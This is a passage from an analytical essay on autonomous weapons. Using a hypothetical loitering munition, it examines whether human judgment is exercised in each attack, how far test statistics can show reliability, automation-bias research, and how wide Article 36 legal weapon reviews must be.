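This is a good objection, and it narrows the argument, which now depends on how much the built-in limits leave for commanders to judge. When a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles far from any other vessel, they leave very little. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always under real-time supervision. So for many weapons now in service, a review may nearly settle whether a normal use is acceptable. The ICRC also sees a trend toward using them against more kinds of target and in more varied surroundings, which would leave commanders more to judge.

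Much was left to human judgment when the Plover was used over the highway. Its sensor limits what it dives on but does not account for people camping nearby. The Plover also has limits on time and area, but someone has to set them. The United States gives the example of an autonomous weapon that forces confine to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares this to artillery fire on an area that is itself a military objective. The comparison is fair, but someone first has to establish that the whole complex is a military objective on the day of the attack.

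Engineers could perhaps build a weapon so restricted that even a thoughtless user could do no wrong with it. A government could truthfully call such a weapon safe even when its users are careless. That claim might be more reassuring than a promise that users will be careful, but it does not mean that a person exercised judgment in each attack.

### Why nobody checks each rifle shot

Armies test and approve rifles, and nobody then demands proof that a soldier exercised judgment before each shot. If the argument works against the Plover, it works equally against rifles, bombs and artillery shells, so it may seem to prove too much. Critics of autonomous weapons might then be asking for something they have never asked of any other weapon. Roorda says that any weapon can be used unlawfully and that worries about accountability are not unique to weapons that find their own targets.

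The argument also applies to rifles, but this is no reason to reject it. A rifle's acceptance trials can't show that a patrol used judgment in a village, just as the Plover's review can't show that anyone used judgment in a particular attack. Defense ministries don't cite rifle trials this way, partly because there is better evidence. An aimed shot, like the launch of a semi-autonomous missile, shows that somebody chose the target, whereas a Plover's dive shows only that a signal matched a description.

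The ICRC likewise holds that autonomous weapons create legal difficulties that do not arise, or not to the same degree, when a person directs force at a chosen target. The qualification about degree matters because a soldier who fires blindly through a wall also doesn't know who will be hit, and the 2018 paper mentions artillery shells and anti-radar missiles already in service that detect certain categories of target and guide themselves to them. The rifle and the Plover are toward opposite ends of a range, and some weapons flown by human pilots are closer to the Plover than one might expect.

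### Judgment spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who observed military exercises and spoke to more than 50 practitioners, describes such a case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018). The ICRC published it as a guest post, and it doesn't represent the organization's position. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast.

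The pilot loads the coordinates and flies until the compound is within range. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb down. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or analyzes the law. Other people did that work before the flight. The pilot trusts them, the computer and the bomb's guidance system.

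Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, follows the work of targeting through the six phases of NATO's process, from the commander's goals to the assessment of results. Control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons, and Ekelhof reports that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of this work. Even in a routine attack by a crewed aircraft, anyone who looked for judgment only in the cockpit might find almost none. Ekelhof concludes that we should ask how the military organization as a whole controls its targeting decisions.

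In the attack over the highway, the commander didn't open the intelligence summary, but an analyst may have studied the road for a week and a lawyer may have approved the search area that morning. If so, people did exercise judgment in the attack, and only the commander, who acted last, was careless. An observer who condemned the attack after looking only at what the commander did would be mistaken.

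Ekelhof is right to look at everyone who contributes to an attack, and the argument should cover them all. But the analyst and the lawyer were studying this highway during this war, so their work was part of the attack, not the approval. The officials who reviewed the Plover years earlier saw none of it. Spreading judgment over many people also makes it harder to establish that anyone exercised it, since each may assume that someone else has checked the road. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in daily routine can lapse into "blind target servicing", and a unit can go through every phase of the process without much thought.

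The F-16's bomb also differs from the Plover in an important way, because the staff had examined that compound at those coordinates. Roorda distinguishes targets that staff have studied individually, such as a particular vehicle at a particular location, from targets that merely belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When NATO forces come across a new member of an approved set, they normally collect more data on it and seek approval before they attack. If the Plover finds a radar that no one has seen before, the staff have no chance to do this, so they must compensate by examining in advance everywhere the radar might be.

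The targeting process can therefore provide judgment for an autonomous weapon, but only if somebody does this extra work. That seems consistent with Ekelhof's conclusion that autonomous technology could, but need not, lead to a loss of human control.

### What control might require beyond ability

Even an investigator who knew everything about the attacks at sea and over the highway would need a criterion to show that one was under human control and the other was not. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, base theirs on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that involve many people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions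 for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose you watch Roger Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which he also won. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but it wasn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

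The same test separates the two commanders. If a ferry had been due to cross, the commander at sea would have seen it in the timetable and moved or delayed the attack. The commander on land would have launched the Plover even if the families had still been camping beside the highway, and it would have dived on the radar next to them. The actual attack on land harmed no civilians, but only by luck, much as the television viewer was right by luck. Tracking need not be perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

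Before fielding, testers can examine the machine's part in tracking, for instance whether the Plover ignores a civilian transmitter, and check whether a trained crew notices a ferry in an exercise. But a new group of people works with the weapon in each attack, and whether they would have responded to a ferry or a family depends on what they looked at that day. The reasons a system tracks can be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's, so built-in limits also have a place in this account.

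Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what the weapon can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Control can fail even if nobody intends misuse, because there may be no single person who understands both. For example, the Plover's engineers might know that it can't detect houses but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while a colonel might accept full responsibility for a raid but believe that the software avoids buildings.

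Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this condition against Roorda. They agree that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians might be in the area, how well the weapon can comply with the law there, how likely the enemy is to tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. The philosophers argue that we can't assume commanders will assess all of this properly just because a procedure tells them to.

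Their wording of the tracing condition leaves a gap, however, because the person only has to be "in the position to understand" the weapon and their own responsibility. The commander on land had taken the training course and had the intelligence summary within reach, and so arguably met the condition without reading any of the summary. This wording makes sense if the aim is to find out who is responsible. In one of the philosophers' examples, a drunk driver is to blame for a crash, even though they were incapable of driving properly at the time, because they had chosen to drink. The commander is likewise to blame for what happens on the highway. But a person can be to blame because they failed to exercise judgment. The careless attack clearly fails only the tracking condition.

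The conditions also don't guarantee a good or lawful decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the attack meets both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands what it does. An attack would also meet them if the commander read the summary, knew that families were camping beside the highway, and launched the Plover without caring what happened to them. That commander would have had more control over the attack than the one who left the summary unopened, but would have done something worse.

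## What test results can say about a single attack

The test report is the closest thing in the approval file to a record of the weapon's behavior. Suppose evaluators fly Plovers past civilian transmitters 300 times, and the Plovers dive on the transmitters six times, an error rate of 2%. Another 300 flights might have produced three mistakes or ten, so a careful report includes a margin of error. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

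The 2% is a rate for Plovers with this software passing transmitters like these on a range like this one. The colonel needs such a figure to weigh the risk to the village, but it can't show whether the dive at 02:31 was one of the mistakes. That would require evidence from the night itself, such as sensor data or a photograph of what the Plover hit.

### A weapon that has never failed

A weapon may also pass every trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for a margin of error doesn't work in this case. With no failures, it gives a margin of zero, as if the weapon could never go wrong. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, compares a run of trials without failures to reading the first pages of a book without finding a typo, which tells the reader something but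 doesn't show that the book has no typos.

A different calculation gives a usable bound. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. We then look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

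For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A weapon that fails ten times in a thousand engagements would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. One that fails five times in a thousand would do so more than one time in five. Lowering the bound to one failure in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean trials, which would use up about 3,000 Plovers if each trial ended in a dive.

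The true rate may be far below the bound. Engineers who understand the sensor may have good reason to think so, and there are methods for combining their knowledge with the trial results. But the evidence for a rate that low has to come from the engineering, because 300 clean trials alone can't show it.

The bound also loosens quickly when we consider only one kind of attack. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups of patients. Suppose that 240 of the 300 Plover flights were over open country, 45 under jamming and 15 near a town. The bound is about 1.2% for open country, 6.4% under jamming and 18% near a town. The colonel, who has a village in the search box, should care most about the last figure, which the overall result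 of 300 trials without a failure does not show.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. For the Plover, the question is whether evaluators checked what every munition dived on or only noted that it hit a transmitter.

### The same weapon on two roads

Even an exact error rate doesn't determine what share of strikes will be wrong, because that also depends on what is in the search area. Imagine a version of the Plover that uses a camera and attacks military vehicles. In trials it selects 95% of the military vehicles it passes and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for military ones. Assume that both figures are exact and hold in the field. The table shows what happens when the weapon examines 1,000 vehicles on each of two roads.

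| | Road at the front | Road far behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 990 |
| Military vehicles selected (95%) | 475 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles selected (2%) | 10 | 19.8 |
| Civilian share of those selected | 10 of 485, about 2% | 19.8 of 29.3, about 68% |

On the second road, about two of every three vehicles the weapon selects are civilian. The weapon, its test report and its approval are the same as on the first road, so the difference comes from the commander's choice of where to use it.

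The 2% in the test report is the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon mistakes for military ones, not the share of strikes that will hit civilians. The two figures are nearly equal at the front because half the traffic there is military, but on the second road they differ by a factor of more than thirty.

Better engineering could in principle make up for a bad choice of road. To return the civilian share on the second road to 2%, engineers would have to cut the error rate from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 5,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 15,000 error-free trials with civilian vehicles to support that lower rate.

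The time limit matters for a similar reason. If ten civilian vehicles pass and no military ones, the weapon has an 18% chance of mistaking at least one of them for a military vehicle. If a hundred pass, the chance is 87%. A commander who leaves the weapon active until it finds a target may therefore be choosing a civilian one without knowing it. This is less of a problem for the original Plover, because few civilian objects emit a signal like an air-defense radar's.

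### When the conditions change

The rates measured on the range may not hold in the field, particularly if the weapon relies on machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples rather than write its rules by hand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the performance of such software degrades unpredictably and without warning outside the conditions of its training. If the camera's software learned from pictures of vehicles in a desert, snow on their roofs might raise the 2% rate to 10%, and the lieutenant's status display would look the same.

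Enemies change the conditions on purpose. The directive requires trials that include possible enemy actions, so testers will have tried some decoys. But they can try only those they think of or have captured, while an enemy can keep experimenting until one works and then build hundreds. The average result across the trial decoys is then of little use, because the Plover will mostly meet the kind that fools it.

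Software updates raise a different difficulty. The 300 clean trials were trials of the old version. If engineers can show that an update touches only the battery gauge, the old results still count. If it changes how the weapon recognizes targets, the run of clean trials arguably starts again from zero. (The directive does require further testing after changes.)

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, since the calculation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times. Suppose the 300 flights all flew past the same three models of marine radar. If the Plover's software handles every radar of a given model alike, testers have in effect run only three trials, and the bound for three clean trials is 63%.

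The same assumption can fail in combat. Two fleets of Plovers might each make ten mistakes in a thousand engagements. In the first, mistakes strike individual munitions at random. In the second, all the Plovers share a software fault that makes them fail together in one situation out of a hundred. If a colonel launches four Plovers, the chance that all four will attack the wrong thing is one in a hundred million with the first fleet and one in a hundred with the second. A test report that gives only the average rate would be the same for both fleets.

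### Whether operators question the machine

A person who could see what the weapon had found might catch a shared fault. The Plover as built doesn't allow this, but reviewers could insist on a version with a video link and an abort command. They would then want to know whether operators abort the attack when the weapon is wrong, since people may rely on a machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

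For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

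In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, close to the civilians' 45.1%. This is hard to interpret because the analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, about as many as there would be if every easier round with AI advice were counted. It therefore probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

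One experiment suggests that test reports may not make operators more careful. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it would usually be sensible outside a laboratory, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. An operator who knows that a weapon has passed its trials might likewise defer to it on a road where the results no longer apply.

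The comparison group came from a larger civilian study by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Its 9,000 adult participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After advice from an AI, people with a middling background in AI switched most often, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI could conceivably leave an operator more deferential than no course at all.

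An earlier pair of experiments gave much worse results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) showed a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, to 135 people in a laboratory and then to 423 online. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

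These figures aren't directly comparable with the cadets', because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for design. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image they had seen for 0.65 seconds. They had nothing left to check, so deferring to a robot that seemed competent was not absurd. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a study of military AI found no automation bias, but warns that it is a single study.

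The AI's speed also seems to matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people in virtual-reality headsets watch the ground from a simulated drone. A colored marker showed whether an AI had classified each object as a target, and participants had two and a half seconds to decide. With an assistant that marked objects instantly, they were right 87.1% of the time when the marker was correct and 50.2% when it was wrong. With a slower assistant, the figures were 90.3% and 61.1%. The sample is small, and the slower assistant was also more accurate, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

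Baker and colleagues then combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When the instant marker was wrong, these teams reached only about 74%, which the researchers attribute to people making the same mistakes at the same time. Shared mistakes can't be the full explanation, since people who are right half the time would gain nothing from a simple majority vote even if they erred independently. Still, crews can share errors just as Plovers can, so eight people who watch the same misleading marker don't provide eight independent checks.

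Members of a real crew can at least talk to each other, but they may not do so. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* describes flight crews who received incorrect automated cues. These crews talked less before deciding and followed the wrong course more often than crews with a paper checklist.

### Rested crews and tired ones

The crews in a demonstration before fielding will have had training and probably a night's sleep, and they know that evaluators are watching. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sleep loss in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Their 36 participants were serving military personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did the task four times, three of them with software that circled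 possible targets. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service.

Tiredness had surprisingly little effect on their accuracy. They found 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% the next morning. They accepted 27% of the false cues when rested, 21% after midnight and 23% at the end. They also worked faster, averaging 73 minutes in the last session compared with 103 when rested.

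But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. This could matter a great deal in an attack, because an operator who feels unsure can ask for another look or call the attack off, and a tired operator may no longer feel unsure when they should. A demonstration that scores only correct answers might therefore not reveal the main effect of fatigue.

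This is better evidence about tired operators than a demonstration with rested ones, but the participants sat in a soundproof booth with a webcam and were not under fire. Observed trials are most informative when crews do badly. If rested, well-trained crews can't catch the machine's mistakes on a range, there is little reason to expect exhausted crews to catch them in combat. If the rested crews do well, their performance is probably near the upper limit of what such crews will achieve in combat.

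In the experiments by Kahn and by Holbrook, about half the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A fielded weapon might also be wrong much less often, perhaps once in a hundred times. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less vigilant with a weapon that does well in its trials.

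*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that may be relevant to weapon tests. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating on only 45.5% of scans with a wrong suggestion, compared with 82.3% of scans with a correct one. Evaluators could test for a similar effect by planting an error late in a shift, without warning, after a long run of correct detections.

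### Limits a commander could use

Testers can address much of this by testing in a wider range of conditions. They can fly the weapon in snow, at dusk, near towns and under jamming, and they can keep crews awake all night, as Smith and colleagues did. They can also turn the results into limits that a commander can apply without knowing statistics.

The camera-equipped Plover selects 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. Suppose the army decides that no more than 5% of the vehicles it selects may be civilian. If m is the share of vehicles on the road that are military, the weapon selects 0.95m military vehicles for every 0.02(1 − m) civilian ones, so it meets the 5% limit only if m is at least 0.29. The manual could therefore tell commanders to use the weapon only where at least three in ten vehicles are military. A superior could enforce that rule, because the directive requires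 commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing. The rule would help a commander much more than knowing only that the weapon passed.

Covering many conditions requires many trials, however. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would come to 18,000. Testers can pool results from similar conditions if they understand why the weapon should behave alike in them. They can also use simulation. The Department of Defense calls for automated tools such as modeling and simulation, whenever feasible, when testers check changed software. But every simulated trial relies on the same model of the world, so they may all repeat the same mistake, however many are run.

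The limit of three in ten is also only as reliable as the staff's estimate of how much of the traffic on the road is military. Suppose they believe 30% is military, because it was last week, but the enemy has since withdrawn and the true figure is 3%. About 40% of the vehicles the weapon selects will then be civilian, even if it performs exactly as it did in its trials.

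## Whether legal review of a weapon must cover the rules on attacks

Military lawyers disagree about how far a weapon's legal review has to go. The lawyers who review the Plover also read its test report. Suppose they are reviewing the version with a camera, which mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. They could treat the error rate as a legal matter and work out on which roads a commander could lawfully use the weapon. Or they could approve the weapon because commanders are able to direct it at military vehicles, and leave the choice of road to the army.

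### What Article 36 requires

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit the use of that weapon, means or method "in some or all circumstances". A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack but isn't itself a weapon. A method is a general way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude. A state that buys a foreign weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

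Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that more than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review their weapons. The small number of known reviews makes it harder to argue that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. The United States has said it doesn't regard the article as customary law. Israel, which also stayed outside the Protocol, reviews its weapons and recommends the practice, but does not call Article 36 a customary duty. Buchan thinks even these countries must do some kind of review before fielding a weapon, because every state has to respect the law of war and ensure that others under its authority do so.

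American lawyers therefore review the Plover under the Pentagon's own rules. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both US Army officers, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that a separate directive on the law of war requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The United States could narrow or widen these reviews without breaching Article 36. Buchan notes that they are already narrower than the article in one respect, because they cover weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare.

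### Normal or expected use

Taken literally, the words "some circumstances" would cover every weapon, since a soldier can always fire a rifle at a civilian. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which the ICRC quotes in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, avoids this by limiting the duty to a weapon's "normal or expected use", so a state doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse.

Normal or expected use is best understood as how a state's own forces will ordinarily use the weapon, including against which targets, in what surroundings and with what procedures for planning an attack. For the Plover, that means attacks on air-defense radars in areas that trained staff have chosen. A commander who deliberately sends the camera version over a road full of refugees is misusing it, and reviewers needn't plan for that.

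Carelessness is harder to classify. If reviewers know that wartime staffs often have only day-old photographs, they should arguably count attacks planned with old photographs as expected use, even if the manual forbids them. The ICRC's guide to legal reviews partly supports this, because it holds that reviewers can't assess a means of warfare in isolation from its expected method of use, so every review must consider how troops will fight with the weapon.

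### The case for a narrow review

Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional form of review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Reviewers first decide whether the item needs a review. They then check whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts it, and whether it breaks the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Finally, they may apply national policy. American reviewers ask much the same three main questions: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a prohibited category.

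A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The Plover easily passes this test, and the camera version probably does too, because on some roads nearly everything it selects is military.

On the narrow view, the review normally stops there. Distinction, proportionality and precautions govern particular attacks, so they are the responsibility of the people who carry out those attacks. This division makes sense because the lawfulness of an attack can depend on circumstances that an examination of the weapon can't reveal. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland after hearing a rustle in the trees, which is likely to be an indiscriminate attack. If the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that woodland, the same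 shot is probably lawful.

Even a narrow review can stop some autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do, and thinks this is likely true of weapons whose software keeps learning during an attack. Reviewers who agreed could reject a Plover with such software without considering where anyone might use it. Buchan would first consider strict conditions, such as allowing the weapon only for defense or in stable, predictable surroundings, and would ban it if the conditions proved inadequate.

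According to McKee and Colclough, American lawyers who have answered the three questions then assess the concept of employment and restrictions on the weapon's use, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

### The case for a wide review

The narrow view assumes that a person picks the target. With the camera-equipped Plover, software sorts military vehicles from civilian ones, and the colonel can't inspect how it does so. If the reviewing lawyers don't examine the sorting either, perhaps no lawyer will. Copeland argues that reviewers must therefore analyze whether a weapon designed to perform targeting functions can comply with the rules on attacks when performing them.

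Copeland proposes an extra step called a functional review. The reviewers identify each function that the rules on attacks govern, the standard of compliance it must meet and the settings in which the weapon will perform it. They obtain performance data and have the weapon tested in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They then decide how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. In 2024, Australia added this step to its guide for military lawyers for a trial of one to two years.

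The step would matter for the camera-equipped Plover. Reviewers who tested it in scenarios based on the two roads in the previous section could approve it for the road at the front and forbid it on the one far behind. A narrow review might approve the weapon without distinguishing between the roads.

Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, also want lawyers to learn how forces will use a weapon, and to apply this knowledge to help write operational guidelines. They add that the details of a weapon's capability are often so highly classified that lawyers, engineers and operators have trouble sharing them.

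Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, argues that autonomous weapons move the work of ensuring compliance from the battlefield to procurement. If so, the engineer who chooses the training pictures is doing part of what a soldier used to do just before firing, and a mistake in those pictures could recur in every attack. This is a strong reason to involve lawyers early. But only the work the machine takes over moves to procurement. The Plover's engineers have taken over recognizing radar signals, while the colonel still decides whether tonight's raid justifies a risk to the village.

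Buchan takes a middle position, arguing that commanders usually know the battlefield better than reviewers and are often the best judges of the three rules, but that reviewers should examine whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow and, if it does, attach conditions to the approval. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist so that the vehicle is deployed only in conditions where its use can comply with the rule of distinction.

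### Distinction can partly be measured

A wide review is most useful for distinction, because testers can measure how often a weapon confuses one kind of object with another. It helps if the targets are plainly military. Backstrom and Henderson describe a munition that could detect a tank, ignore it as a low priority and keep searching for a mobile missile launcher. They presume that software can recognize such high-priority targets more easily because they are clearly military, though this wouldn't be true of an ambulance that the enemy was misusing as a command vehicle.

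Reviewers still need a pass mark, and the law doesn't specify a number. Backstrom and Henderson point to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which asked whether attackers could reasonably believe, in their circumstances and with their information, that an apparently civilian object was serving a military purpose. Some armed forces require "reasonable certainty" instead. Both standards apply to the particular object under attack, so a weapon's error rate alone can't show whether they are met. At the front, about 98% of the vehicles the Plover selects are military, which many lawyers would probably accept as reasonable certainty. On the other road the figure is 32%, which nobody should accept. Reviewers can therefore set a pass mark only for a weapon's use on a particular kind of road.

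Sensors also can't detect some differences that matter in law. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them for personal gain, the law still protects the thief from attack, but a thief who is helping the enemy loses that protection while doing so. A camera would record the same scene in both cases, so testers would need to know the thief's motive to judge whether an autonomous weapon had classified the thief correctly.

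Objects pose a similar problem, because an object is legally a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. Under that limit, a review could settle most questions of distinction before fielding, and a review of the original Plover comes very close to doing so.

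### Proportionality depends on the value of this attack

A proportionality judgment compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the expected military advantage. Reviewers can estimate the harm, but they have no way of knowing the military advantage. Testers can measure how far the Plover's fragments fly, and analysts can estimate how many people would be hurt if it hit a radar next to an occupied house.

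An attack could be lawful on one night and unlawful on another, even if the weapon, the target and the danger to civilians are the same, because the military value of destroying the target can change. For example, a radar that guides missiles might stand beside a family's house. On the first night, sixty aircrew are about to fly within range of the missiles, so destroying the radar is worth a great deal. On the second, bad weather has grounded the bombers and the enemy is about to abandon the radar anyway, so destroying it is worth very little.

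The advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation, as the ICRC points out, so if reviewers assigned each type of target a standard value in advance, that value would be wrong on at least one of the two nights. Backstrom and Henderson observe that weighing harm against advantage is also somewhat subjective and likely to differ from person to person, so even reviewers who somehow had all the colonel's information might reach a different answer.

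A review can still identify weapons and software that are likely to cause disproportionate harm. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks suspected fighters to their homes so that the armed forces can attack them there. People make the final decisions, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but Buchan classes it as a means of warfare that needs review. Reviewers can foresee that families are likely to be nearby, including when the target is a low-ranking fighter of little military value. Buchan would have them warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. This would be useful, but officers would still have to make the estimate for each house.

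### Precautions depend on the alternatives

Some precautions in attack depend on the weapon's design. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons should either allow users to monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time, or have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize themselves, with a backup. Reviewers can check for all of these features, and the Plover has at least a self-destruct timer.

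However, the ICRC holds that such features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If the colonel's unit has a missile that could destroy the same radar, and its video link would let someone call off the attack when a family appears, the colonel may have to use that missile instead. The reviewers can't know what the unit will have in stock, or whether jamming will make the link useless that night. They can say that the Plover offers fewer ways to protect civilians than other weapons, and leave the colonel to find out which of those are available.

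### Whether the law requires a human to judge

The argument so far rests on the premise that a person must make these assessments. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects that premise, arguing that the Protocol's rules on precautions "prescribe a particular analysis" and don't require human judgment in targeting decisions. In the future, a weapon might do the analysis as well as a person, or better. Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human beings as a product of its history that could change.

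If Jensen is right, a wide review could achieve much more. Suppose a future Plover received live intelligence, counted the people near each radar, compared the expected harm with the value of the raid and did not attack when the expected harm was excessive. Reviewers could test whether it did this reliably, and their approval would be good evidence that the required analysis took place in each attack.

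The ICRC replies that the law places these duties on people. The Protocol expressly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States can act only through human beings, who remain accountable for their decisions. Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person has to assess whether those tasks are enough to make a particular attack lawful.

The two sides also read the positions of governments differently. Jensen finds that states' views vary too widely to support a rule that people must be involved in selecting and engaging targets. The ICRC cites two texts. In 2019, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgment is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and in a 2022 statement, 70 states called for appropriate human control and judgment. But a government could endorse both texts and still think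 that a commander's judgment before launch is enough. Britain, for instance, argued in 2019 that human control comes from the combined effect of many safeguards over a weapon's life.

The ICRC interprets the present law better, since a duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack is most naturally read as a duty on people. That doesn't mean they must do every part of the analysis themselves. The law already lets a pilot rely on a computer to calculate when to release a bomb. Jensen's argument is more persuasive as an account of how much people might one day delegate. The Plover can't compare harm with advantage, so for now a person has to. If a future weapon did make the comparison, its approval might show that attacks with it were lawful, but not that a person had judged them, which American policy requires in any case.

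### How much the widest review would remove

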